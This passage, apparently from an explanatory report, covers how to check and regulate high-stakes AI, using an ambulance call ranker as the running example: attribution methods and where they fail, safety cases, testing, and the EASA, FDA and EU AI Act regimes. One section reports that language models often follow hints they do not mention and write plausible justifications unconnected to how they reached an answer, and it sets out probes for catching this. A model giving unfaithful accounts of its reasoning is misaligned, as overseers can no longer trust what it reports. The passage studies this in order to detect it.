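The main reason changed in 47% of cases for two older text classifiers and in 12.5% for four large language models. The gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. Removing words changed the main reason most often, in 83% of cases for the older models, against about 3% for synonyms. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because the edit sometimes removes the word that was the main reason. The researchers work for Workday, a business software company, and used film reviews and news articles,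 so an ambulance service would have to repeat the test on its own notes.

A stable explanation can still be false. For example, software that always named the patient's age as the main reason would pass every stability test. An explanation can also be unstable because it faithfully describes a model that reacts erratically to small edits, and in that case the inspector has found a fault in the model.

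### When methods disagree

Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction, by a neural network, that a patient had diabetes:

- Plain gradients put a score for family history first.
- SHAP put glucose first and counted body mass index (BMI) as evidence against diabetes.
- LIME counted glucose and BMI as evidence for diabetes, and insulin as evidence against it.
- Integrated Gradients also counted glucose and BMI in favour, but blood pressure against.

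Such conflicts are common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

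Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things. A gradient measures how the network's output responds to a slight change in the patient's data, while SHAP compares her with a background population. Taking a majority vote among methods therefore makes little sense. A doctor who wants to know how BMI affected the result should test a specific change on the network, such as lowering the patient's BMI by five points and checking whether it still predicts diabetes.

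### What better software cannot fix

Readers could misinterpret Shapley credits even if software computed every credit exactly. Suppose a patient has a body temperature of 34°C. Her risk is higher than an average caller's, so temperature gets a positive credit. A reader might conclude that a higher temperature would raise her risk, but warming her would lower it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its credits sum to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get on its own.

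The proof relies on the baseline, which makes the credit depend on the model's behaviour far from the case at hand. Near the patient, risk might rise with temperature in one model and fall with it in another. The researchers can adjust each model elsewhere so that temperature gets the same credit in both. Someone who sees only the credit then can't tell which model produced it. Any test based on the credit alone has sensitivity and specificity that sum to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

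The theorem assumes a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and concerns the worst case within that class, so the credits might still be reliable for a particular ambulance ranker. But the researchers found similar results on real data when they varied an input and compared the effect with the credits. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

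The theorem is also relevant to the ventilator networks. According to McDermid and colleagues, DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients closely. An input can receive zero credit under Integrated Gradients and still affect the output, so the regulator should rerun the networks with the age changed. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times.

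Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might treat other people that the output alone did not rule out. By this definition, SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative for differentiable functions. The same methods become informative once the model's complexity is suitably limited, for example by a maximum tree depth. The regulator should therefore ask the provider for evidence of such a limit along with the explanation.

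Ranking inputs by importance is also difficult when they carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. One training run may produce a model that relies on breathing rate, and the next a model that relies on reported breathlessness, with equally good predictions. A faithful ranking has to change from one run to the next, and a fixed one will be wrong about some of the models. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it reports such inputs as tied. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

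They recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1%. This average suits a regulator who wants to know which inputs matter to this kind of model regardless of the random seed, but not an accident investigator, who has to explain the version that was running on the night of the accident. That version may have relied on breathing rate alone.

### Choosing an explanation under the AI Act

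Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten explanation methods that work on any type of model. They scored each from 1 to 5 on aspects of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They then weighted the scores by how firmly each part of the Act demands the property, and left out methods that work at the wrong stage or scope. Under the Act, an explanation for an affected person has to be short and concern one decision, while technical documentation has to be detailed and cover the whole model.

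SHAP had the highest overall scores for all three groups of duties, between 0.76 and 0.84 out of 1. LIME received the lowest possible mark for stability and for resistance to manipulation. These figures are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP full marks for faithfulness because, in their view, it leaves out only inputs that are irrelevant to the output. That is hard to reconcile with the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, since an input that SHAP gives zero credit may still affect the output. Sovrano and colleagues' ranking could help a provider draw up a shortlist, but a regulator should not accept the use of SHAP as evidence that an explanation is correct.

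*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring providers to state how far each explanation holds. Its example is a loan applicant who is refused and told that more savings would have changed the result. She will probably assume that even higher savings would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false. On the paper's sample card, which uses old data, the bank advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the decision.

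A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP with a model of heart disease. In one example, the credit for age rises among older patients, although one patient's predicted risk would fall if only her age increased. A chart for age alone does not show that the credits of other inputs also change with age. The card's software therefore takes the 50 patients most similar to her, varies the age of each, and draws a band around the resulting changes in the prediction. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the chart as the effect of age.

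The researchers think the cards could help providers with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs. For AI built into certain regulated products, the article will apply from 2 August 2028, eight months later than for stand-alone systems. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings, and the band on the doctor's card is a technical idea that itself needs explaining. Even so, to fill in a card, a provider must first find out where the explanation fails.

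### The case for interpretable models

An overseer might prefer a model that needs no separate explanation to check. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Günther and colleagues quote her objection that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong".

An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case would be as complicated as the model. A shorter one must be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives it can't tell where. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the output. The results on informativeness support Rudin's argument to some extent, because if a model has to be simple before explanations of it become reliable, the provider may as well use a model that people can read.

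McDermid and colleagues accept that a need to understand the model may limit the choice to interpretable ones, but they consider these less powerful than many alternatives. If an interpretable ambulance-ranking model overlooked more dying patients than an uninterpretable one, choosing it would harm those patients. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that a driver could use an explanation at the moment a driverless car acts. In that case, a more powerful model may be justifiable, provided that investigators can analyse it after an incident.

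The dispute is largely about how much accuracy the readable model would lose. The loss differs from task to task, and a provider can measure it. It is likely to be greatest with images and sound, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself, and may be small where the inputs are answers to set questions. The ventilator study doesn't show how large the loss would be for its own task, because it compares two neural networks and includes no readable model. A regulator could require the provider to train a readable model on the same data and report how many more patients it would misjudge, in total and by group. If the difference is too small to measure, the case for the unreadable model is weak.

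A middle course is to use an *additive model*, which sums one effect for each input. A person can read these effects as a set of curves. Günther and colleagues point out in their paper on explanation cards that Shapley credits for such a model do show how the prediction changes with each input. But in the example with two symptoms, an additive model that gave the right scores to patients with one symptom or neither would give 0.40 instead of 0.60 to a patient with both. The designers could add a term for that pair of symptoms and keep the model readable, but they would have to know which pairs matter.

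A readable model can still predict the wrong thing, and staff may still miss its errors. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting mistakes.

### Language models that state their reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Given the call-taker's notes, it might write that the woman with stomach pain is breathing normally and has stable signs, and then place her third. This text, called a *chain of thought*, resembles the account a court would expect from a human dispatcher. It is also easier to read than a list of Shapley credits, and so more tempting to believe.

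*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a model's chain-of-thought reasoning can be unfaithful. It may contain statements that do not represent how the model reached its answer, or it may omit something that affected the answer.

Researchers often test for omissions by adding a suggested answer, or hint, to the question. They check whether the model's answer changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. In an ambulance service, the hint might be a call-taker's remark that the patient "sounds fine". The model could lower the patient's rank because of this remark but mention only her breathing in its reasoning.

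Some results are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison used only hints about what the user believed, on one multiple-choice test, and the three models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) are now old. Findings on model size conflict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* associates larger models with less faithful reasoning, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) associates them with more faithful reasoning. An overseer should therefore test the version in service and not rely on results for related models.

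The task matters as well. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports, but a 2026 study found that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. A long calculation is thus better evidence than a few sentences in support of a judgement that the model could have made at once. Four probes, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes, help to tell these apart:

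- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert an error into the reasoning. The answer should change.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the reasoning was unnecessary.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns the same idea into three measurable conditions. The reasoning should determine the answer (sufficiency), it should contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and changing it should change the answer (necessity). The third condition detects when a model takes its answer straight from the prompt and then writes a plausible defence of it, even one that fits the answer perfectly.

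These probes show whether the answer depends on the written text, but an overseer also wants to know whether the facts cited in it made a difference. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor cited as decisive in the reasoning. If the model ranked the woman third because she was breathing normally, her rank should rise when an auditor changes the note to say that she is struggling for breath. The auditor then restores the note and changes something missing from the reasoning, such as the language she speaks. If her rank changes, the reasoning left out something important. Because a language model may answer differently between runs, the auditor has to repeat each version several times or fix the settings so that the output does not vary.

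Developers can also train models to do well on such measures, as *Position* suggests. This might make the reasoning more honest, or it might only improve scores on familiar tests, so an auditor should keep some test cases secret.

An auditor can also explain a language model's answer without relying on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues' method deletes one word at a time and needs only the model's confidence in each possible answer. A 60-word note takes 61 queries, which is practical in an audit but probably too slow for a dispatcher. If "sounds fine" matters most but is missing from the stated reasoning, the auditor knows which calls to examine next.

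## Approving a system before it enters service

A regulator has to decide whether to approve the ambulance ranker before it has ranked any real patient. She has the provider's documents and data, the test results, and the power to ask for more. She needs justified confidence in the system, which McDermid and colleagues call assurance. For conventional safety-critical software, developers can follow established standards to provide it. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that those standards gave no basis for assuring a trained model, and regulators are still writing replacements.

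### From conditions of use to a decision

The regulator starts by setting the conditions of use. It might approve the ranker only for adults who need an ambulance but not urgently, in one region, with one set of questions and a trained dispatcher at the screen. Engineers of driverless cars call these conditions the *operational design domain*. Test results hold only under these conditions, so the approval would not cover later use of the ranker for children.

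Within these conditions she lists the hazards, meaning the situations that could lead to harm:

- The model gives a low score to a patient who is getting worse.
- The scores stop updating, and the dispatcher doesn't notice.
- The software attaches a call-taker's notes to the wrong patient.
- Dispatchers grow used to the ranking and stop questioning it.

An explanation of the model helps mainly with the first of these. The others concern the software around the model and the people who use it.

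Each hazard then needs a testable requirement, such as a limit on the share of seriously ill patients in the bottom half of the list. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers always trade one kind of error against another. A driverless car may brake for many harmless objects so that it detects more pedestrians. In an ambulance queue, neither kind of error is safer, because moving one patient up moves another down. The regulator should therefore ask who chose the balance between errors, and why.

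The regulator should question the data in the same way. McDermid and colleagues expect developers to be able to explain why they chose a dataset, and to show that it is balanced by gender or race, or that it covers every type of road junction in the country where a car will drive. For the ranker, the regulator would want to know how many of the training calls went through an interpreter. She should also insist on testing the ranker with some calls the developers never had, because a team that tunes its model against a test set for long enough will do well on that set.

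She has options besides approving or rejecting the software. She could let it run for three months without showing dispatchers its rankings, then compare the rankings with what happened to the patients. She could also set a maximum wait for every patient, whatever their score, to protect people even when the model is wrong in a way that nobody foresaw.

### Reading an assurance case

The provider often argues for approval with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. For the ranker, one of these narrower claims might be that callers who speak little of the local language do not wait dangerously longer because of the ranking.

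| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The training data includes enough of these callers | Number of interpreted calls, with the patients' outcomes | The service never recorded language |
| Short or garbled notes do not lower a score by themselves | Shapley credits for words in past notes, then tests with only the wording changed | The score falls when the symptoms stay the same |
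| The model misses no more seriously ill patients in this group than in others | Error rates by language on past calls | Too few serious cases to compare |
| Dispatchers notice when the notes are too thin to rank | Simulated shifts with planted cases | Dispatchers follow the ranking anyway |

The explanation belongs in the second row. Suppose the credits show that the phrase "caller unclear" tends to lower scores. The regulator has found a possible hazard that an average error rate would have hidden, and she can ask the provider to fix it before anyone is hurt. If the phrase gets no credit, she learns much less, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an input with zero credit can still affect the output. The claim must therefore rest on the tests with changed wording, and the explanation helps to choose which words to change.

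McDermid and colleagues warn that presenting an interpretation of a system as more rigorous and complete than it is will lead people to trust the system without good reason. This mistake is easy to make in an assurance case, where a chart of how much each word contributed to the system's output appears in the same column as a count of missed patients and looks like equally strong evidence.

A whole assurance case can also fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and so missed the hazard. A regulator should therefore read the case as an opponent would, looking for hazards missing from the list and asking what evidence would have made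 the provider withdraw each claim. A provider who can't answer has probably collected only evidence in favour.

### How much a clean test record proves

Testing can replace argument in showing that a system is safe from common failures, but rarely from fatal ones.

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$ needs a run so long that a system with rate $p$ would survive it only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-pn}$ equal to 0.05 gives:

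$$n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They put the death rate on American roads at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, they calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Three thousand cars would need about five months, but they would be driving on public roads, and the regulator has yet to decide whether to allow that. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

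The calculation makes four assumptions:

- *The trials are independent.* A thousand cars with the same software in the same snowstorm may all make the same mistake.
- *The failure rate stays constant.* Strictly, the count starts again whenever the provider retrains the model.
- *The test resembles real use.* Miles on dry suburban roads say little about fog.
- *The testers notice every failure.* A death on the road is hard to miss, but nobody may find out that a patient who recovered should have gone first.

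Even when all four hold, the result doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. The result also compares the system with an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It gives no information about who is at risk, so a car that was safer for its passengers but more dangerous for cyclists could pass.

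A call-ranking system's safety is harder to establish for small groups of callers. If the regulator will accept at most one dangerous ranking in 10,000, the system needs about 30,000 calls without one to show that it meets the limit. Suppose that 2% of callers speak little of the local language. The service would have to handle 1.5 million calls to get 30,000 from that group, which would take about eight years at 500 calls a day. Running the model on old calls is faster, but only works if the records show which language each caller spoke and what happened to each patient.

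Testers can reduce the distance required by counting injuries and crashes, which are more frequent than deaths. At the rates in *Driving to Safety*, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the failure-free distances fall to 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. This method assumes that the system's ratio of minor to deadly failures matches a human driver's. That assumption would not hold for a vehicle that never bumps a parked car but occasionally fails to recognise a pedestrian. Testing therefore gives a regulator good evidence about ordinary performance, but for rare disasters the regulator depends on the hazard list, simulations of particular dangers, and safeguards that work independently of the model.

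### Aviation: rules still in preparation

Aviation regulators already approve equipment whose failures must be extremely rare, and they have begun to adapt their methods to trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work together with one (Level 2). The paper separates the explanations that a pilot or controller needs during operation from those that developers, certifying authorities and investigators need before and after it.

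In a 2026 discussion paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. That evidence covers much of what the ranker's regulator wanted:

- defined requirements, and tests against them, including tests of robustness
- control over how people collect, select and label the data, and over its quality
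- performance monitoring, and a record of which version is in use
- a clear link to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service as a whole

The discussion paper adds that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it, so approval cannot rest on the finished software alone. It lists users, organisations and authorities, but not passengers, as needing information about the system's purpose. EASA also advises authorities to treat explainability together with the other themes rather than as a separate checklist, so a good explanation could not make up for weak test results.

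None of this guidance is yet binding law. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The terms of reference base the work on the concept paper, and EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers models that learn from data with or without labels. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. Until such rules are in force, manufacturers can use the guidance to see what EASA is likely to ask for, but they cannot tell from it what will be enough for approval.

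### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no separate approval for AI. Software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment is generally a medical device, and its maker follows one of the ordinary routes for devices. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, while makers of the riskiest devices must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules for manufacturers' quality systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485.

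Explanation can determine whether the FDA reviews a product at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, although software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, without having to rely primarily on the software. The intention is sensible, but the rule gives providers a commercial reason to display an explanation, and a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model might help secure the exemption as well as an accurate one would.

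For AI products that do need review, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers describe the model and its data, report performance in relevant subgroups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. It also includes a sample model card, a short summary for users of what the model does and how well it performs. The guidance emphasizes the information a clinician needs to use the device properly, which is close to what EASA wants for a pilot.

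Medicine is ahead of aviation in dealing with models that change. Normally, a significant change to a device requires a new submission. A law of 2022 lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, after which the maker can carry out the planned changes without returning for permission. The agency's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

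1. A description of each planned modification, which should keep the device within its intended use.
2. A protocol for making it, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The Swedish researchers who retrained their dispatch model twice during a trial could have described both updates in such a plan. The regulator would then be approving a procedure and would have to judge whether its pass marks would catch a bad version. Average accuracy would be a poor pass mark, because a retrained model could improve overall while getting worse for people who need an interpreter. A better plan would block any update that increases the number of seriously ill patients missed in any of the named groups.

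### What the EU AI Act makes a provider write down

The EU's AI Act approaches approval through documents. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system has to prepare technical documentation before selling it, keep the documentation up to date, and show in it that the system meets the Act's requirements. The contents are in Annex IV, and much of the list asks people to account for their own choices:

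- the general logic of the system, and what its designers meant it to optimise
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- where the data came from, and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it
- accuracy for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system
- why the chosen measures of performance are appropriate
- test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible
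- any changes that the provider has planned in advance

The Act requires justification as well as description, which would include the Swedish team's reasons for the weights it gave its four outcomes. However, a provider could meet the wording with a few bland sentences. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends the option of using a simplified form from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, and outside assessors have to accept the form. A small company can build a dangerous ranker as easily as a large one can, so what the form leaves out matters a great deal.

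The organisation that buys the system receives a shorter document, the instructions required by the transparency duties of Article 13. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. They must also cover human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect logs. The provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". These are two of the most useful items, so an ambulance service should ask for both in its contract and not rely on the provider's reading of those words. Article 13 serves deployers, and the patient's right to an explanation comes from a different part of the Act.

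### Who checks the provider's work

*Conformity assessment* is the check that a system meets these requirements. Under Article 43, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this check itself, without a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes the ambulance ranker because it covers dispatch and patient triage, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes. Unless some other law applies, no outside regulator has to approve the ranker before it enters service. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process matches that documentation.

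| System | Who assesses it under the AI Act | When the requirements start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call ranking | Provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components for road traffic or for water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk police tools other than biometric ones | Provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for police | A public authority, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
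| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Notified body, as part of the medical device procedure | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Nobody under the Act; sector authorities apply their own law | When sector rules adopt them |

For critical infrastructure, much depends on whether an AI system counts as a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 excludes systems that serve only efficiency, convenience or similar purposes, but it includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts traffic lights to shorten queues is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could turn every light at a junction green. The provider makes this judgement first, and a provider that gets it wrong may never prepare the documents that would reveal the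 mistake.

Self-assessment is reasonable because the provider knows the system best, there are few qualified assessors, and the authorities can still inspect later. But the provider gains from a favourable result, and the first outsider to read the ranker's file may be someone investigating a death. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses, taking account of how well self-assessment works and how many assessors are available.

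Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, if the ranker also counts as a medical device, the medical device procedure determines who assesses it. When that procedure requires outside assessment, a notified body also checks the ranker against the AI requirements. Two rankers with the same code could therefore face very different scrutiny, depending on whether their providers describe them as medical products or as tools for managing a queue.

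Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two groups. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. Section B includes laws on civil aviation and motor vehicles, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B, and that none of them contains the duties on documentation or transparency. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector laws. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to further parts of aviation law.

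A duty to "take into account" requirements is weaker than a duty to apply them, and it leaves the approval of driverless cars to vehicle regulators. This makes sense if those regulators do write the rules, because they know far more about brakes and crashes than a general AI authority would. In the meantime, a member state may let providers test these cars in real conditions if it adopts a framework for testing and agrees a testing plan with the provider.

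A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented do not count as substantial. The American scheme is similar, but the FDA reviews the plan before anyone relies on it, whereas the ranker's provider would approve its own.

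### What authorities can obtain

Under Annex VII, a notified body can check more than the provider's documents. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. It can also require further tests, and run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking the system has failed. It also audits the provider periodically.

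For self-assessed systems, the equivalent powers belong to *market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that police products on sale. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and data sets they need for their work. They can obtain source code only if they need it to judge conformity and if tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

This order of access suits many inspections, because testing a ranker on past calls will usually reveal more than reading its code. However, Article 74 mentions source code but not the parameters, which determine a trained model's output. Annex VII does mention them. The Swedish team's code was the same before and after retraining. An inspector who had only the code and the data would need to train the model again, and might not get the same one. The general product laws that Article 74 leaves in place may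 allow an authority to demand the parameters, but an express power would be safer.

Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also use the file. Article 77, as amended, lets them obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authority, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. Where necessary, the surveillance authority must request missing material from the provider or deployer. An equality body that suspected the ranker worked poorly for callers with foreign accents could then check the error rates by group, if the provider had measured them.

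The Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. It supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, including critical infrastructure and systems provided by police forces. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it. During an inspection, officials may copy records and ask staff for oral or written explanations. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

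### The case for and against the delay

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months for those uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the rules on conformity assessment, but assessors have nothing to check until the requirements apply.

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessment were all late, which raised the cost of complying. This is a good argument, since early certificates might have meant little. Without standards, a provider that assesses itself has to invent its own measure of success. The problem is worse for biometric systems, because Article 43 requires outside assessment when official standards do not exist, and few bodies would have been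 ready to do it.

However, the delay will also leave some systems exempt after the new date. A system that enters the market before then does not have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly, and neither do later copies of the same model. If the system is for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. A ranker launched in September 2026 for a public ambulance service would have had to comply at once under the old dates, but its provider and deployer now have almost four years. One built for private operators may never have to comply. Providers also have a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design alone afterwards, even where a redesign would make the system safer.

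Several of the postponed duties hardly depend on standards. A company can write down what it optimised, where its data came from and how often the model failed for each group without waiting for a committee to agree on a format. Lawmakers could have delayed the certificates and kept these duties, so that authorities and buyers had this information in the meantime. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and if the standards are late again, providers will be able to make the same case for another delay.

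A public body can act sooner. An ambulance service that buys a ranker in 2026 can use the contract to require the supplier to provide the Annex IV documents and the error rates by group, and to let the service test the model.

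## Auditing a system from outside

An ambulance service whose contract lets it test its ranker still needs someone to run the tests. Suppose the ranker has been in use for a year, and the service hires an outside auditor to find out whether the ranker works worse for callers who speak little of the local language. The auditor's work has six steps: settle which claim to test, choose the kind of access, draw a sample, run the tests, check that the evidence is genuine and report the limits. She has to settle the claim before anyone sees results, because otherwise the provider, which hopes for a good result, can pick whichever claim the results support.

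### Fixing the claim

Nobody can test whether a ranker "is fair" until someone specifies what would count as evidence against it. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a claim should name what is being assessed, the required behaviour with its pass mark, and the conditions. Their paper is about robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change, but the rule suits other audits too. For the ranker, the claim might be: "On live calls from January to June, version 3 put seriously ill patients in the bottom half of the list equally often in both language groups." A good result would not show how the model performs on a new set of questions.

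American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. As Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell unequally on Black defendants. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in every group. Both statements can be true of one tool, as these invented figures show:

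| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Defendants labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk labels that prove right | 350 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get one as those in group B. An auditor who chose her measure after seeing the table could report either result. For the ambulance service, the better measure is the share of seriously ill patients the model misses, because a wrong ranking can kill them.

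### Choosing the access

With *black-box access*, an auditor sends inputs to the system and sees its outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal or deployment information, and *white-box access* lets the auditor examine all of the model's internals. *Outside-the-box access* covers material outside the model itself, such as source code, training data, documents and internal test results.

| Access | What the ranker's auditor gets | What she can establish | What stays open |
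|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A ranking for any notes she submits | Error rates by group, and whether a change of wording changes a rank | Whether real patients get the same answers as she does |
| Grey-box | Also risk scores, version numbers and samples of live logs | How close a patient came to another rank, and whether test answers match live ones | Which part of the model causes a fault |
| White-box | Also the parameters and intermediate calculations | Whether an output really follows from its input | Why the developers built the model this way |
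| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal tests and interviews | Whether the training data included these callers, and whether the provider already knew of a problem | How the live system behaves, unless she also tests it |

Researchers disagree on these labels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training data in white-box access, while Owotogbe and colleagues exclude it. A contract should therefore list the items the auditor will receive.

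In practice, the level of access depends on who is inspecting the system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams usually have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and users have only black-box access, although they notice failures in everyday use that controlled tests miss.

Brundage and colleagues wrote their list of access types for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Most of it applies to a ranker as well:

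| Category | Examples from the list | Use in auditing the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| System access | Queries, the live version, a version with few safeguards, internals, parameters | Testing new cases and rerunning old ones |
| System information | Specifications, version history, internal evaluations, logs | Finding out which version ranked which call |
| Governance and process | Board minutes, incident reports, approval emails, staff interviews | Learning who chose the balance between errors |
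| Operations | Attending meetings, following a task from start to finish | Seeing what dispatchers do when the scores freeze |
| External feedback | Complaints, bug reports, letters from researchers | Finding failures that nobody logged |
| Public information | Published papers, regulatory filings | Comparing public claims with internal results |

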